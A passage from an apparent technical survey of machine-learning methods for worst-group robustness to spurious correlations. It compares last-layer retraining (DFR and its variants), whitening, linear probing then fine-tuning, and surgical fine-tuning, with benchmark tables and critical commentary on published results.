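Training the extractor without the minority examples improved the final model on three of the four datasets, by more than 8 points on CelebA and CivilComments. On Waterbirds the result was 0.3 points lower, well within the noise, although the paper claims an advantage on all four. The advantage of the Waterbirds validation set may therefore be due more to its size than to the extractor not having been trained on it.

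This suggests that when the training set has group labels and there is no spare validation data, rare examples may be more useful for fitting the head than for training the extractor, where ERM gives them almost no weight.

### Results on four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with six other methods. The table shows three of them, with average accuracy in brackets. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) has access to the same labels as DFR and uses the labelled validation set to estimate group labels for the training data.

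| Worst-group accuracy (average), % | ERM | Group DRO | SSA | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 91.4 (93.5) | 89.0 (92.2) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.9 (92.9) | 89.8 (92.8) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 77.7 (81.4) | 76.6 (79.9) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 69.9 (88.9) | 69.9 (88.2) | 70.1 (87.2) |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by 8.8 to 41.4 points. It beat group DRO by 1.5 points on Waterbirds, trailed it by 3 points on MultiNLI, and came within a point of it on the other two datasets. Average accuracy was 4 to 5 points lower than ERM's on every dataset except MultiNLI. Those averages give more weight to the majority groups, where the shortcut works.

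Unlike group DRO, DFR needs no group labels on the training set, but these benchmarks have large validation sets. CelebA's is 12% of the size of its training set, Waterbirds' is 25% and MultiNLI's is 40%. A practitioner who labels a few hundred random examples may find very few from the smallest group.

Building a balanced subset takes fewer labels if one searches for the rare group only within the class that contains it. For CelebA, the hair colours are already known, so finding the blond men requires checking the gender of only the 3,056 blond people in the validation set. Men and women are about equally common among the non-blond people, so roughly 400 more labels would complete one balanced subset. The total is about 3,500 gender labels, compared with nearly 20,000 for the whole validation set.

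### How many layers to retrain

With a balanced set available, one might retrain more than the head. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced different parts of the fine-tuned network with random weights and trained those parts on the balanced held-out data. In a separate run, they fine-tuned the whole network on the same kind of data, starting from the ImageNet weights and skipping the biased training set:

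| Part trained on balanced held-out data | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Last two layers | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last residual block | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers, from random weights | 35.6 | 77.8 |
| All layers, from ImageNet weights | 89.3 | 84.4 |

The 35.6% comes from training a ResNet-50 from scratch on a few hundred pictures, which leaves it with no useful bird features. It therefore doesn't show the effect of fine-tuning too much of the network. Training all layers from ImageNet weights gave 89.3%, about 4 points below retraining only the head of the fine-tuned network.

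That 4-point difference also reflects the data, because the ImageNet run never used the 4,795 biased training images. So the biased images evidently helped the extractor, in line with the earlier comparison of features before and after fine-tuning. None of these runs continued to train all layers of the biased model from their learned weights on balanced data. The results show that a few hundred balanced examples are better spent on the head than on rebuilding deeper layers, but they do not rule out small corrections to those layers. (Which layers to update on the biased data itself is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

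### When there are few group labels

DFR is the natural choice when a validation set has group labels and enough minority examples. When there are fewer labels, most methods for guessing which examples belong to the minority start from the mistakes of a biased model, because a model that relies on the background tends to misclassify birds on unusual backgrounds.

**Automatic feature reweighting.** *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), by Qiu and colleagues, replaces DFR's group labels with the confidence of the ERM model. The researchers set aside part of the training data, train the network on the remainder, and retrain the head on the part set aside. Example $i$ gets a weight proportional to

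$$\frac{e^{-\gamma p_i}}{n_{y_i}},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the ERM model gives to the correct class and $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in that class. With $\gamma = 0$, this only balances the classes. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $p_i = 0.1$ counts about 34 times as much as one from the same class with $p_i = 0.9$. A penalty also keeps the new head close to the original one, which reduces overfitting to the small held-out set.

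In one of the paper's examples, $\gamma = 4.4$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, fairly close to 25% each. But low confidence can have other causes. A mislabelled picture, or a waterbird half hidden by reeds, also gets a large weight, whatever its background. Choosing $\gamma$ by worst-group accuracy also still requires some group labels.

*Towards Last-Layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) introduces selective last-layer fine-tuning, which selects examples instead of weighting them. It fine-tunes the head on held-out examples that the ERM model misclassifies, or on those where its prediction differs from that of another version of the model, such as an earlier checkpoint. Finding these differences requires no labels, so only the selected examples need class labels. The method came close to DFR on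 the same four benchmarks with less than 3% of the held-out class labels, though the researchers still used group labels to select the final model.

**NeuronTune.** Zheng and colleagues' NeuronTune (2025) looks for suspicious features rather than suspicious examples. Take a feature that responds to land. Among waterbirds, it will usually be high in the pictures the model gets wrong and low in those it gets right. Holstege and colleagues describe the score for feature $j$ and class $y$ as

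$$s_{yj} = \operatorname*{median}_{\text{wrong}}\lvert h_{ij}\rvert - \operatorname*{median}_{\text{right}}\lvert h_{ij}\rvert,$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ for example $i$, and both medians are over held-out examples of class $y$. The method drops any feature whose score exceeds a threshold for at least one class, then retrains the head on the rest. It needs no group labels, even for tuning.

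Holstege and colleagues tested a simplified version that selects features once, instead of alternating between selection and training as the original does. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy depended on how they scaled the remaining features and was higher with whitening than with standardization. Dropping suspect features therefore did not remove all the bias that a head could learn.

**Project-Probe-Aggregate.** Zhu, Cui and colleagues, in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), work with frozen features from CLIP, the model trained on images and their captions. They make the first classifier deliberately worse at its task so that its errors reveal the minority groups more clearly. The method has three steps:

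1. CLIP's text encoder turns phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird" into vectors. The researchers remove the directions of these vectors from the image features and train a linear classifier on what is left. With much of the information about the bird gone, the classifier relies more on the background.
2. They mark the training examples that this classifier gets wrong. Class and mark together define four estimated groups, and a second linear classifier learns to predict the group.
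3. They add up the weights of the two groups in each class, which gives an ordinary head with one score per class.

The second classifier also corrects for group size. If $h_g$ is its score for group $g$ and $\hat\beta_g$ is that group's share of the training data, the loss for an example from group $\hat g$ is

$$-\ln\frac{\exp(h_{\hat g}+\tau\ln\hat\beta_{\hat g})}{\sum_{g}\exp(h_g+\tau\ln\hat\beta_g)}.$$

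With $\tau = 1$, training subtracts 4.6 from the score of a group with 1% of the data. The classifier has to learn a higher score for that group to compensate, and this higher score remains when the subtraction is dropped at test time.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the final head minimises the average error over groups. Strictly, the best rule adds the probabilities of the groups within a class, after correcting for group size. Adding the groups' weights amounts to adding the logarithms of those probabilities instead. The two rules agree if each group's score is the sum of a part for the bird and a part for the background, but they can differ otherwise.

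All the methods in their comparison used frozen CLIP features:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM head | 7.9 | 65.9 | 11.9 | 28.3 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 48.4 | 73.4 | 53.4 | 70.0 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 84.3 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 |
| DFR | 73.2 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| Group DRO | 75.1 | 90.8 | 84.1 | 88.3 |

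Project-Probe-Aggregate beat DFR and group DRO in three of the four columns, although those two methods use true group labels in training. The correction for group size seems to contribute the most. Without it, worst-group accuracy with the ResNet-50 dropped to 54.4% on Waterbirds and 29.4% on CelebA. Replacing the estimated group labels with true ones raised the full method's worst-group accuracy only slightly, to 86.8% and 91.5%.

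The estimated groups contained many errors. On Waterbirds, the marked examples included 80.4% of the worst group, but only 44.3% of the marked examples belonged to it. Zhu and colleagues also used group labels on the validation set to select the final model for both datasets, so their results may not hold for someone with no group labels at all.

### Whitening the features

Whitening can help even when nobody has group labels. It changes the scale of the features before fitting the head, and the earlier section on measurement described its large effect on a head fitted to biased Waterbirds data. If the covariance matrix of the features is $U\Lambda U^{\top}$, with the directions of variation in $U$ and their variances in $\Lambda$, the whitened features are

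$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}(x-\bar{x}),$$

where $x$ now stands for a feature vector and $\bar{x}$ for the average one.

Unlike whitening, standardization leaves the features correlated. In the example with a core feature $c$ and a spurious feature $s$, both features take the values ±1 and agree 95% of the time, so their correlation is 0.9. They already have equal variances, and standardizing them changes nothing.

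L2 regularisation penalises a head's squared length, which is 1 for a head that uses only $c$ and 0.5 for the head $0.5c + 0.5s$. Both heads give majority examples exactly the same scores. The penalty therefore favours the mixture, even though the mixture gives every minority example a score of zero. After whitening, the penalty equals the variance of the head's scores, which is 1 for the first head and 0.95 for the second. The mixture's penalty is now only slightly smaller, so the few minority examples can shift the solution towards $c$.

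Whitening can also amplify noise, because it divides by the standard deviation in each direction and so can greatly magnify directions with almost no variance. In Holstege and colleagues' simulations, this did the most harm when there were about as many noise features as examples. They therefore use a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the estimated variances before the division. On the real benchmarks, the estimator made no statistically significant difference.

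The benefit depended on the dataset and on how the researchers fitted the head:

| Head | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the biased training set | Better than raw or standardized features | Better than raw or standardized features | No significant difference |
| DFR | Better than raw or standardized features | No significant difference | No significant difference |
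| Automatic feature reweighting | Better than raw or standardized features | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| NeuronTune, simplified | Better than standardized features only | No significant difference | Slightly worse (0.8 points) |

These results measure worst-group accuracy with a fine-tuned ResNet-50 or BERT. Results were similar for newer networks with heads fitted to the biased training set. The exception was CelebA with a vision transformer pretrained by DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, where standardization did about as well as whitening.

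Whitening helps if the spurious feature accounts for a large part of the variation. This is plausible for Waterbirds, where the background covers much of each picture. A single "never" in a sentence may have a much smaller effect on BERT's features. On MultiNLI, whitening moved the head towards directions with less variance, but worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. Negation also changes what a sentence means, so a head that ignores it entirely would make other mistakes.

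Whitening has less to correct in DFR because DFR's balanced subsets already remove the correlation between label and background. The gain on Waterbirds may come from the unusually small subsets in this experiment. Holstege and colleagues used a validation set as biased as the training set, so they trained each head on only 52 images. They also used an L2 penalty instead of DFR's usual L1. Whitening mixes the original features, so it may not combine as well with L1, which drops individual features.

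### Skin lesions and mixed features

Medical images provide a harder test for DFR than birds pasted onto backgrounds. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to separate malignant from benign skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign pictures contain a coloured patch stuck to the skin, while none of the malignant ones do. To get the missing group for validation and testing, the researchers added patches to malignant pictures digitally. They then refitted the head on 240 validation images, 60 from each group:

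| Accuracy (%) | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant without patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The paper's worst-group accuracy of 85.8% after DFR is for the group that was worst under ERM. By the usual definition, the worst group after DFR is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by 13.3 points, not 21.4.

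Much of the change may come from class balance rather than from patches. The training set has about 7.5 benign lesions for every malignant one, whereas the refitting data have equal numbers. A head fitted to equal classes will classify more lesions as malignant, even if its use of patches is unchanged. On test lesions without a patch, the new head correctly identified roughly 100 more malignant lesions but also misclassified about 275 more benign ones. Lowering the original model's decision threshold might have produced a similar trade-off, and comparing DFR with that adjusted model would separate the effect of class balance from any change in the use of patches.

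The digitally added patches make the table harder to interpret. Under ERM, they had almost no effect on the accuracy for malignant lesions (65.0% with and 64.4% without), which is odd if the model treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. After DFR, accuracy was higher with a patch in both classes. A linear head that counted a patch as evidence for one class would lose accuracy in the other. Perhaps the new head could distinguish added patches from real ones, or the benign lesions photographed with patches were easier cases.

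Le and colleagues also used activation maps to see which parts of the picture individual features respond to. Some features responded only to the lesion, and some mainly to the patch or the edges of the picture. Others responded to the lesion in pictures without a patch but to the patch in pictures that had one. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero but kept some of these mixed features. The last layer can change how much a feature counts but cannot separate its response to the lesion from its response to the patch, although it may be able to cancel the unwanted response with another feature. The researchers caution that activation maps may not be accurate.

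### The balance of the held-out set

The class balance of the refitting data matters on the standard benchmarks too. In a master's thesis, *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, Zhang (2025) examined last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, and attributes its success mainly to better group balance in the held-out set, even when no group labels are used. The thesis rejects explanations based on neural collapse, the tendency of a network's features for each class to contract to a single point late in training, and on convergence to the widest margin.

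Results from the standard Waterbirds validation set call for caution because both bird types are evenly split between land and water there, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. A method that uses no group labels can therefore benefit from the way the dataset's creators balanced the backgrounds. In a practitioner's own held-out data, the groups will probably be as unbalanced as in training, and most waterbirds will still be on water after the classes are balanced.

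### When the feature is missing

A new head can only use what the extractor still provides. Kirichenko and colleagues show how this limit depends on the strength of the correlation, using handwritten digits in five classes, each with its own usual colour. They trained a small network from random weights:

| Share of training images with the usual colour | ERM, worst group (%) | DFR, worst group (%) |
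|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

The same network reached 94.5% when trained on digits with no link between colour and class. At correlations up to 95%, a new head recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. At 100%, it remained 17 points short, even though it was trained on held-out images in which colour was unrelated to class. ERM's worst-group accuracy was zero at both 99.5% and 100%, so that figure alone could not show how much a new head would recover.

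A lack of refitting data can't explain every such shortfall. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognise objects more by texture than by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new head to 1.2 million stylized images, in which texture no longer indicates the class. They tested it on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. For a network with all its layers trained on the stylized images, the share of decisions based on shape was 81.4%.

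## Linear probing first, then fine-tuning

A new head can only use features that survived fine-tuning, so a practitioner may prefer to protect those features during fine-tuning itself. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT) tries to do this by starting with a better head. It first trains a head on the frozen pretrained features, then trains all the weights. Some practitioners already used this sequence as a rule of thumb when Kumar and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for feature distortion.

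### The procedure

1. Freeze the pretrained extractor, run the training examples through it and fit a linear head to the stored features.
2. Put this head on the network. If the probe used standardized or whitened features, convert its weights back first, because the extractor still outputs raw features.
3. Unfreeze the extractor and train all the weights, usually with a small learning rate.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

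Kumar and colleagues fit the head by logistic regression with an L2 penalty. For fine-tuning, they tried six learning rates on most datasets and chose the rate and stopping point using validation data from the training distribution. If those data contain the same shortcut as the training set, both choices favour models that use it. LP-FT takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning because fitting the probe adds little.

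On DomainNet, Trivedi and colleagues chose a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ for full fine-tuning and $3\times10^{-7}$, a thousand times lower, for the second stage of LP-FT. They also had to freeze the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the activations inside the network, to get acceptable results. A comparison of LP-FT with full fine-tuning therefore often varies the learning rate as well as the starting head.

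### Why a good starting head keeps the features in place

In the linear network described earlier, the gradient for the extractor contains the vector of training errors, $r = XB^{\top}v - Y$, as a factor. So does the gradient for the head:

$$\nabla_v \hat{L} = 2BX^{\top}r.$$

If the starting head already fits the training data exactly, $r$ is zero and neither layer changes. A random head starts with large errors, and fine-tuning changes the extractor to reduce them while the head is still poor.

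Proposition 3.7 in Kumar and colleagues' paper applies this to perfect pretrained features, meaning that $B_0$ equals the ideal extractor up to a rotation. Linear probing then finds the ideal head, and fine-tuning changes no weights. The error on the new test distribution is zero throughout, whereas fine-tuning from a random head keeps it above zero at every point in training. In the example with $c$ and $s$, a starting head of 1 likewise gave zero loss and left the weights unchanged.

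The researchers acknowledge that this result is limited. With perfect features, probing alone has zero error, so there is no reason to fine-tune. They could not prove an upper bound on the error for imperfect features, where fine-tuning might help. The proof also assumes that only one head can fit the training data. If $c$ and $s$ always agree and the extractor outputs both, many heads fit equally well.

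### Results on the ten distribution shifts

On the training distributions, LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy, 0.6 points above full fine-tuning and 2.8 above probing. It averaged 68.9% on the ten shifted test sets, 9.6 points above fine-tuning and 2.7 above probing:

| Training data and test data | LP-FT (%) | Gain over probing | Gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 90.7 | +5.6 | +8.3 |
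| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 93.5 | +10.8 | +1.2 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 62.3 | −0.9 | +1.6 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 82.6 | +0.4 | +4.8 |
| DomainNet sketches, other styles | 80.7 | +1.0 | +25.2 |
| Satellite images, other continents | 36.8 | +0.2 | +4.8 |
| ImageNet, average of four test sets | about 60.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |

(The ImageNet average follows from the other rows and the overall average.) Much of the gain over probing comes from the two CIFAR-10 tests. LP-FT scores within about a point of probing on Entity-30, the new subtypes of Living-17, DomainNet and the satellite images, so the fine-tuning stage added little. The paper counts LP-FT as best or tied for best on all ten test sets, but it scores slightly below probing on Entity-30, by less than the error bars.

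The exception on the training distributions is FMOW, the satellite dataset, where LP-FT scored 51.8% on familiar regions and full fine-tuning scored 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the pretrained features were not good enough for this task. That would fit the theory, since weak features need to change and LP-FT changes them less than full fine-tuning does.

LP-FT moved the features much less than full fine-tuning did. On Living-17, the feature vectors moved by an average of 0.0011 for familiar pictures and 0.0009 for new subtypes, about 17 and 19 times less. The paper rounds both ratios to 20.

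Trivedi and colleagues got similar results on Living-17 and DomainNet. On DomainNet, LP-FT scored 79.9% on the shifted test sets, level with probing and far above fine-tuning. But when they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL, full fine-tuning scored higher (89.6%) than LP-FT (87.8%), the reverse of Kumar and colleagues' result. Both groups started from a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2. The two groups' LP-FT scores on STL differ by 3 points and their fine-tuning scores by 7, so the advantage of LP-FT may depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned full fine-tuning.

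### How long to probe

Stopping the probe early leaves more error for the second stage to correct, which gives the features more room to change. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, analyse this for networks of any depth. With a linear head, one small step of gradient descent changes the features $z_j$ of input $j$ by approximately

$$\Delta z_j \approx \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} K_{jn}\,V^{\top}(e_{y_n}-p_n).$$

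Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of training examples and $V$ the matrix of head weights, with one row per class. The vector $e_{y_n}$ has a 1 for the correct class of example $n$ and 0 elsewhere, and $p_n$ holds the predicted probabilities. $K_{jn}$ describes how an update for example $n$ carries over to input $j$.

Ren and colleagues define initial energy as the average length of $e_{y_n}-p_n$ at the start of fine-tuning. Training the linear probe for longer normally lowers it. Low initial energy helps if the pretrained features already suit the task, but hinders the network if they don't.

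The researchers varied the number of probing epochs from 0 to 200 and then fine-tuned each network fully. Three of their ten combinations show the range of outcomes:

| Pretraining | New task | No probing (%) | 200 epochs (%) | Best number of epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without labels (MoCo) | Flowers | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet with labels | STL | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with labels | Flowers | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |

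In all ten combinations, the number of probing epochs that did best on validation data beat both no probing and 200 epochs on the test set, though in seven of them it beat the better of the two by less than 1 point. No probing beat 200 epochs in six combinations, so a fully converged probe is a poor default. Long probing did worst on Flowers with features from CIFAR-10, where the probe itself could fit only 7% of the training images.

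Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned networks after seven different lengths of probing, then attached every head to every extractor, for 49 combinations. Extractors fine-tuned after little or no probing worked badly with the other networks' heads. After longer probing, the heads were almost interchangeable, which suggests that these extractors had kept much the same arrangement of features.

Label smoothing is an alternative to stopping early. The probe trains towards softened targets, such as 0.9 for the correct class plus 0.1 spread evenly over all the classes. Fine-tuning uses the ordinary labels, so even a converged probe leaves some error to correct. With 200 epochs of probing, smoothing beat the best unsmoothed result in five of the ten combinations, but it did not help when the pretrained features were unsuitable.

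All these results are ordinary accuracies, and the best length of probing for minority groups may be different.

### The size of the head

Probing also increases the norm of the head's weights. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, measured this in RoBERTa-base, a language model similar to BERT. On CB, a small dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the norm rose from 0.95 to 24.8 during probing. On RTE, a similar dataset, it rose from 0.78 to 31.0. Full fine-tuning left both norms almost unchanged, at 0.96 and 0.78.

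The growth comes from the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. Once the head ranks the correct class highest for most examples, scaling up its weights makes the predictions more confident and lowers the loss further. Full fine-tuning can also lower the loss by changing the features, but probing trains only the head.

The formula for $\Delta z_j$ contains $V$ once, so a head ten times as large makes the first change in the features ten times as large, all else equal. The features then pass through the same large head, so the output changes a hundred times as much. The features therefore need to move only a tenth as far to produce a given change in the output. The errors $e_{y_n}-p_n$ and the learning rate are also usually smaller after probing, which further reduces movement.

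When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning, heads with larger norms almost always led to smaller changes in the features. At the same norm, LP-FT still changed the features less than full fine-tuning did, so the head's norm only partly explains the difference. Their theory approximates the network by its first-order response to weight changes and covers a single epoch.

The network's predictions can change even when its features move only slightly. On CB, Tomihari and Sato estimated that about 20% of the initial change in the outputs came through the features in full fine-tuning, compared with almost 100% in LP-FT. Anguita and colleagues' theory, described earlier, gives a similar reason for caution, because in their diagonal networks a very large new head made fine-tuning proceed as though pretraining had never happened.

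Large heads can also make predicted probabilities too extreme. Tomihari and Sato grouped RTE predictions by confidence and compared confidence with accuracy in each group. The average gap was about the same after full fine-tuning (21.2%) and LP-FT (21.7%), but the largest gap was bigger after LP-FT (64.0%) than after full fine-tuning (53.1%). Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant fitted on validation data, reduced the largest gap to 13.9% for LP-FT and 25.9% for full fine-tuning. This scaling does not change which class has the highest score, so worst-group accuracy stays the same.

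### When the probe has learned the shortcut

Everything so far assumes that the probe finds a good head. A probe trained on biased data may instead give the background a large weight, and fine-tuning then starts from that head.

To extend the earlier example, suppose the pretrained extractor outputs both $c$ and $s$ as separate features, and the two always agree in training. A probe that starts from zero splits the weight evenly and predicts $0.5c + 0.5s$. This fits every training example, so the second stage changes nothing. The core feature is preserved, but every minority example scores 0. Full fine-tuning from a zero head ends with the same prediction, although it changes the features. If the extractor's background feature is twice as strong, so that it outputs $c$ and $2s$, the probe predicts $0.2c + 0.8s$. LP-FT then keeps a predictor that misclassifies every minority example.

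Training examples that break the pairing can leave energy for the second stage. A probe on Waterbirds might, for example, give the correct class a probability of 0.98 for each of the 4,555 majority images and 0.3 for each of the 240 minority images. The sum of $1-p$ would then be 91 over the majority and 168 over the minority, so the minority images would supply almost two thirds of the initial energy despite being only 5% of the data. Fine-tuning might use it to improve the bird features, or just to memorise those 240 images. If the probe has already memorised them, as a head on 2,048 features can, this energy is missing.

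The head also affects the direction of the update. In the formula, $V^{\top}$ multiplies the errors, so a feature to which the head gives no weight initially receives no direct update. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a head fitted to a simple shortcut can therefore keep the second stage from developing more complex features. The bias may then persist in the network as trained, but this could be an advantage for someone who plans to refit the head afterwards, because an ignored core feature stays close to its pretrained state.

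### A test with photographs and digits

To test this, Trivedi and colleagues built their own version of Dominoes, with a CIFAR-10 photograph as the core feature and a handwritten digit as the spurious one. They paired each of the ten classes with its own digit in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. The network was again the ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2.

For the main test they took the photographs from STL instead of CIFAR-10 and paired them with digits at random. About nine in ten test images thus broke the usual pairing, which makes the score close to an average over minority groups. It is not a worst-group accuracy, and it includes the change from CIFAR-10 to STL. A second test set kept the usual digits, so the drop from one to the other indicates how much a model relies on them:

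| | Random digits, 95% (%) | 99% (%) | 100% (%) | Drop from usual digits, 95% (points) | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 79.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 18.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2 | 36.3 | 27.0 | 37.9 | 63.0 | 70.9 |
| LP-FT | 84.2 | 78.1 | 75.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 20.5 |

With random digits, LP-FT was 24 to 49 points more accurate than full fine-tuning. This gap, on data with a strong shortcut, came from the starting head together with the settings of the second stage.

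At 95% correlation, LP-FT also beat probing, by 5.1 points with random digits and 6.4 points with the usual digits, so the drop between the two grew slightly. The second stage therefore seems to have improved recognition in general while leaving the probe's reliance on the digits about the same. Trivedi and colleagues instead conclude that a moderate change in the features helps to reduce this reliance when the correlation is not extreme. With random digits at 99% and 100%, LP-FT was slightly less accurate than probing, and its drop was again slightly larger.

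These results fit the prediction that LP-FT inherits the bias of its probe. They also show that starting full fine-tuning from a mildly biased probe can be far better than starting from a random head. The probe's bias was mild here, presumably because ImageNet features describe photographs of objects much better than they describe small digits. Waterbirds may be less favourable to LP-FT, since a biased head lowered the ResNet-50 probe's worst-group accuracy there by about 19 points.

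Trivedi and colleagues did not refit the heads after training. Part of full fine-tuning's deficit may therefore come from the head rather than the features, so the experiment cannot show how much of the photograph's content the fine-tuned features still held.

### Changing the probe

If the second stage keeps the probe's habits, the cheapest place to correct them is the probe itself. Trivedi and colleagues tried three modifications, none of which needs group labels:

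- **Virtual adversarial training** finds the small change to a feature vector that alters the head's prediction most, and penalises the head for that sensitivity.
- **Uncertainty-driven perturbation** shifts each feature vector in the direction that makes the head least certain, so the head has to find a boundary with a wider margin.
- **A soup of probes** trains 5 to 20 sparse heads together and averages their weights, in the hope that they rely on different features.

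On Dominoes with random digits, these variants beat ordinary LP-FT by at least 2 points and full fine-tuning by at least 20. Applying uncertainty-driven perturbation during fine-tuning instead of during the probe lowered accuracy by up to 4 points. Virtual adversarial training also worked better in the probe, but by a smaller margin.

On ordinary tasks, the benefit depended on the dataset. The variants made almost no difference on Living-17 and brought slight gains on DomainNet. After training on CIFAR-10, virtual adversarial training raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0% on the two shifted test sets, and from 69.2% to 74.4% on images corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects. The features changed about as much as in ordinary LP-FT, so less feature distortion cannot explain the improvement.

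### Worst-group results and balanced probes

Dominoes is the closest thing to a worst-group test of LP-FT, and published LP-FT results on Waterbirds or CelebA appear scarce. Recent comparisons tend to use other baselines. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, covers Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Its named baselines include ERM, group DRO and several newer methods, but not LP-FT.

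Another option that seems untested in published work is to fit the probe to balanced held-out data and then fine-tune on the biased training set. Fine-tuning would start from a head that hardly uses the background, but the head might not stay that way, because the cross-entropy loss never reaches exactly zero. For example, suppose the extractor outputs $c$ and $s$, the balanced head uses only $c$, and the two features agree in 95% of the training data. Every example is equally well classified at the start, so the gradient for the weight of $s$ is 0.9 times the gradient for the weight of $c$, and the head immediately starts to use the background. The minority examples would reverse this if training continued long enough. A large, confident head would slow the drift, since the gradients shrink as the predicted probabilities approach 1.

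One could instead use the same balanced examples to refit the head after the second stage, as Kirichenko and colleagues do after ordinary fine-tuning. No further training on biased data would then undo the refit. Refitting would also provide the missing measurement, since comparing DFR accuracy after LP-FT and after full fine-tuning would show whether the smaller movement of the features preserves more of the core feature.

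## Freezing part of the network or limiting the update

LP-FT lets every weight change and relies on a good starting head to keep the changes small. Other methods limit the changes directly, by freezing some weights or keeping all of them near their pretrained values. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from general distribution shifts, such as corrupted photographs or sketches, and a method can do well on those without improving accuracy on minority groups.

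### Training one block of layers

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) first train the whole network on a large source dataset, then freeze all but one block of neighbouring layers and train that block on a small labelled sample from the target distribution. For Waterbirds, the source is the usual biased training set, and the target sample has 400 images, 100 from each group. The method therefore starts from an already biased model and needs balanced data to correct it.

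| Task | Change from source to target | All layers (%) | Best single block (%) | Where the best block was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | corrupted images | 79.9 | 82.8 | first |
| ImageNet-C | corrupted images | 50.7 | 51.6 | first |
| Living-17 | new subtypes | 92.8 | 93.2 | middle |
| Entity-30 | new subtypes | 79.3 | 81.2 | middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | class labels in reverse order | 85.9 | 93.8 | last layer |
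| Waterbirds | balanced groups | 88.0 | 89.9 | last layer |
| CelebA | balanced groups | 82.2 | 86.2 | last layer |

The paper describes these figures as average accuracies, but those for Waterbirds and CelebA are probably worst-group accuracies. The unadapted models score 31.7% and 27.8% on these datasets, whereas even a model that used only the background would average 50% across four equal groups.

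On CelebA, training only the last layer on a few hundred balanced images clearly beat training all layers on them. The gap on Waterbirds was about as large as its standard error. All layers in these runs started from the biased model's weights, a case missing from Kirichenko and colleagues' layer ablation, where the retrained deeper layers always restarted from random or ImageNet weights.

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network. If a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix $A$, changing the first layer's weights from $B$ to $BA^{-1}$ restores the original hidden values, so the last layer can stay the same. If the inputs stay the same but the labels are rescaled, changing the last layer is enough. They place Waterbirds and CelebA in this second category, which assumes that the biased extractor still encodes the bird or the hair colour. If a perfect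 correlation has kept the extractor from learning the core feature, a middle block might be a better choice than the last layer, but they did not test such a case.

They also prove that training only the first layer can beat training both layers when the target data contain a few new input directions. Full fine-tuning changes the head to fit the new directions, so the head no longer suits old directions that are missing from the small target sample. Freezing the head prevents this feature distortion.

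Target sample size matters a good deal. With 62 labelled satellite images from Africa, full fine-tuning of a CLIP model lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 29.2%, while training only its last three blocks raised it to 46.1%. With a larger CLIP model, the two methods reached nearly the same accuracy, at 52.9% and 52.4%.

### Freeze then Train

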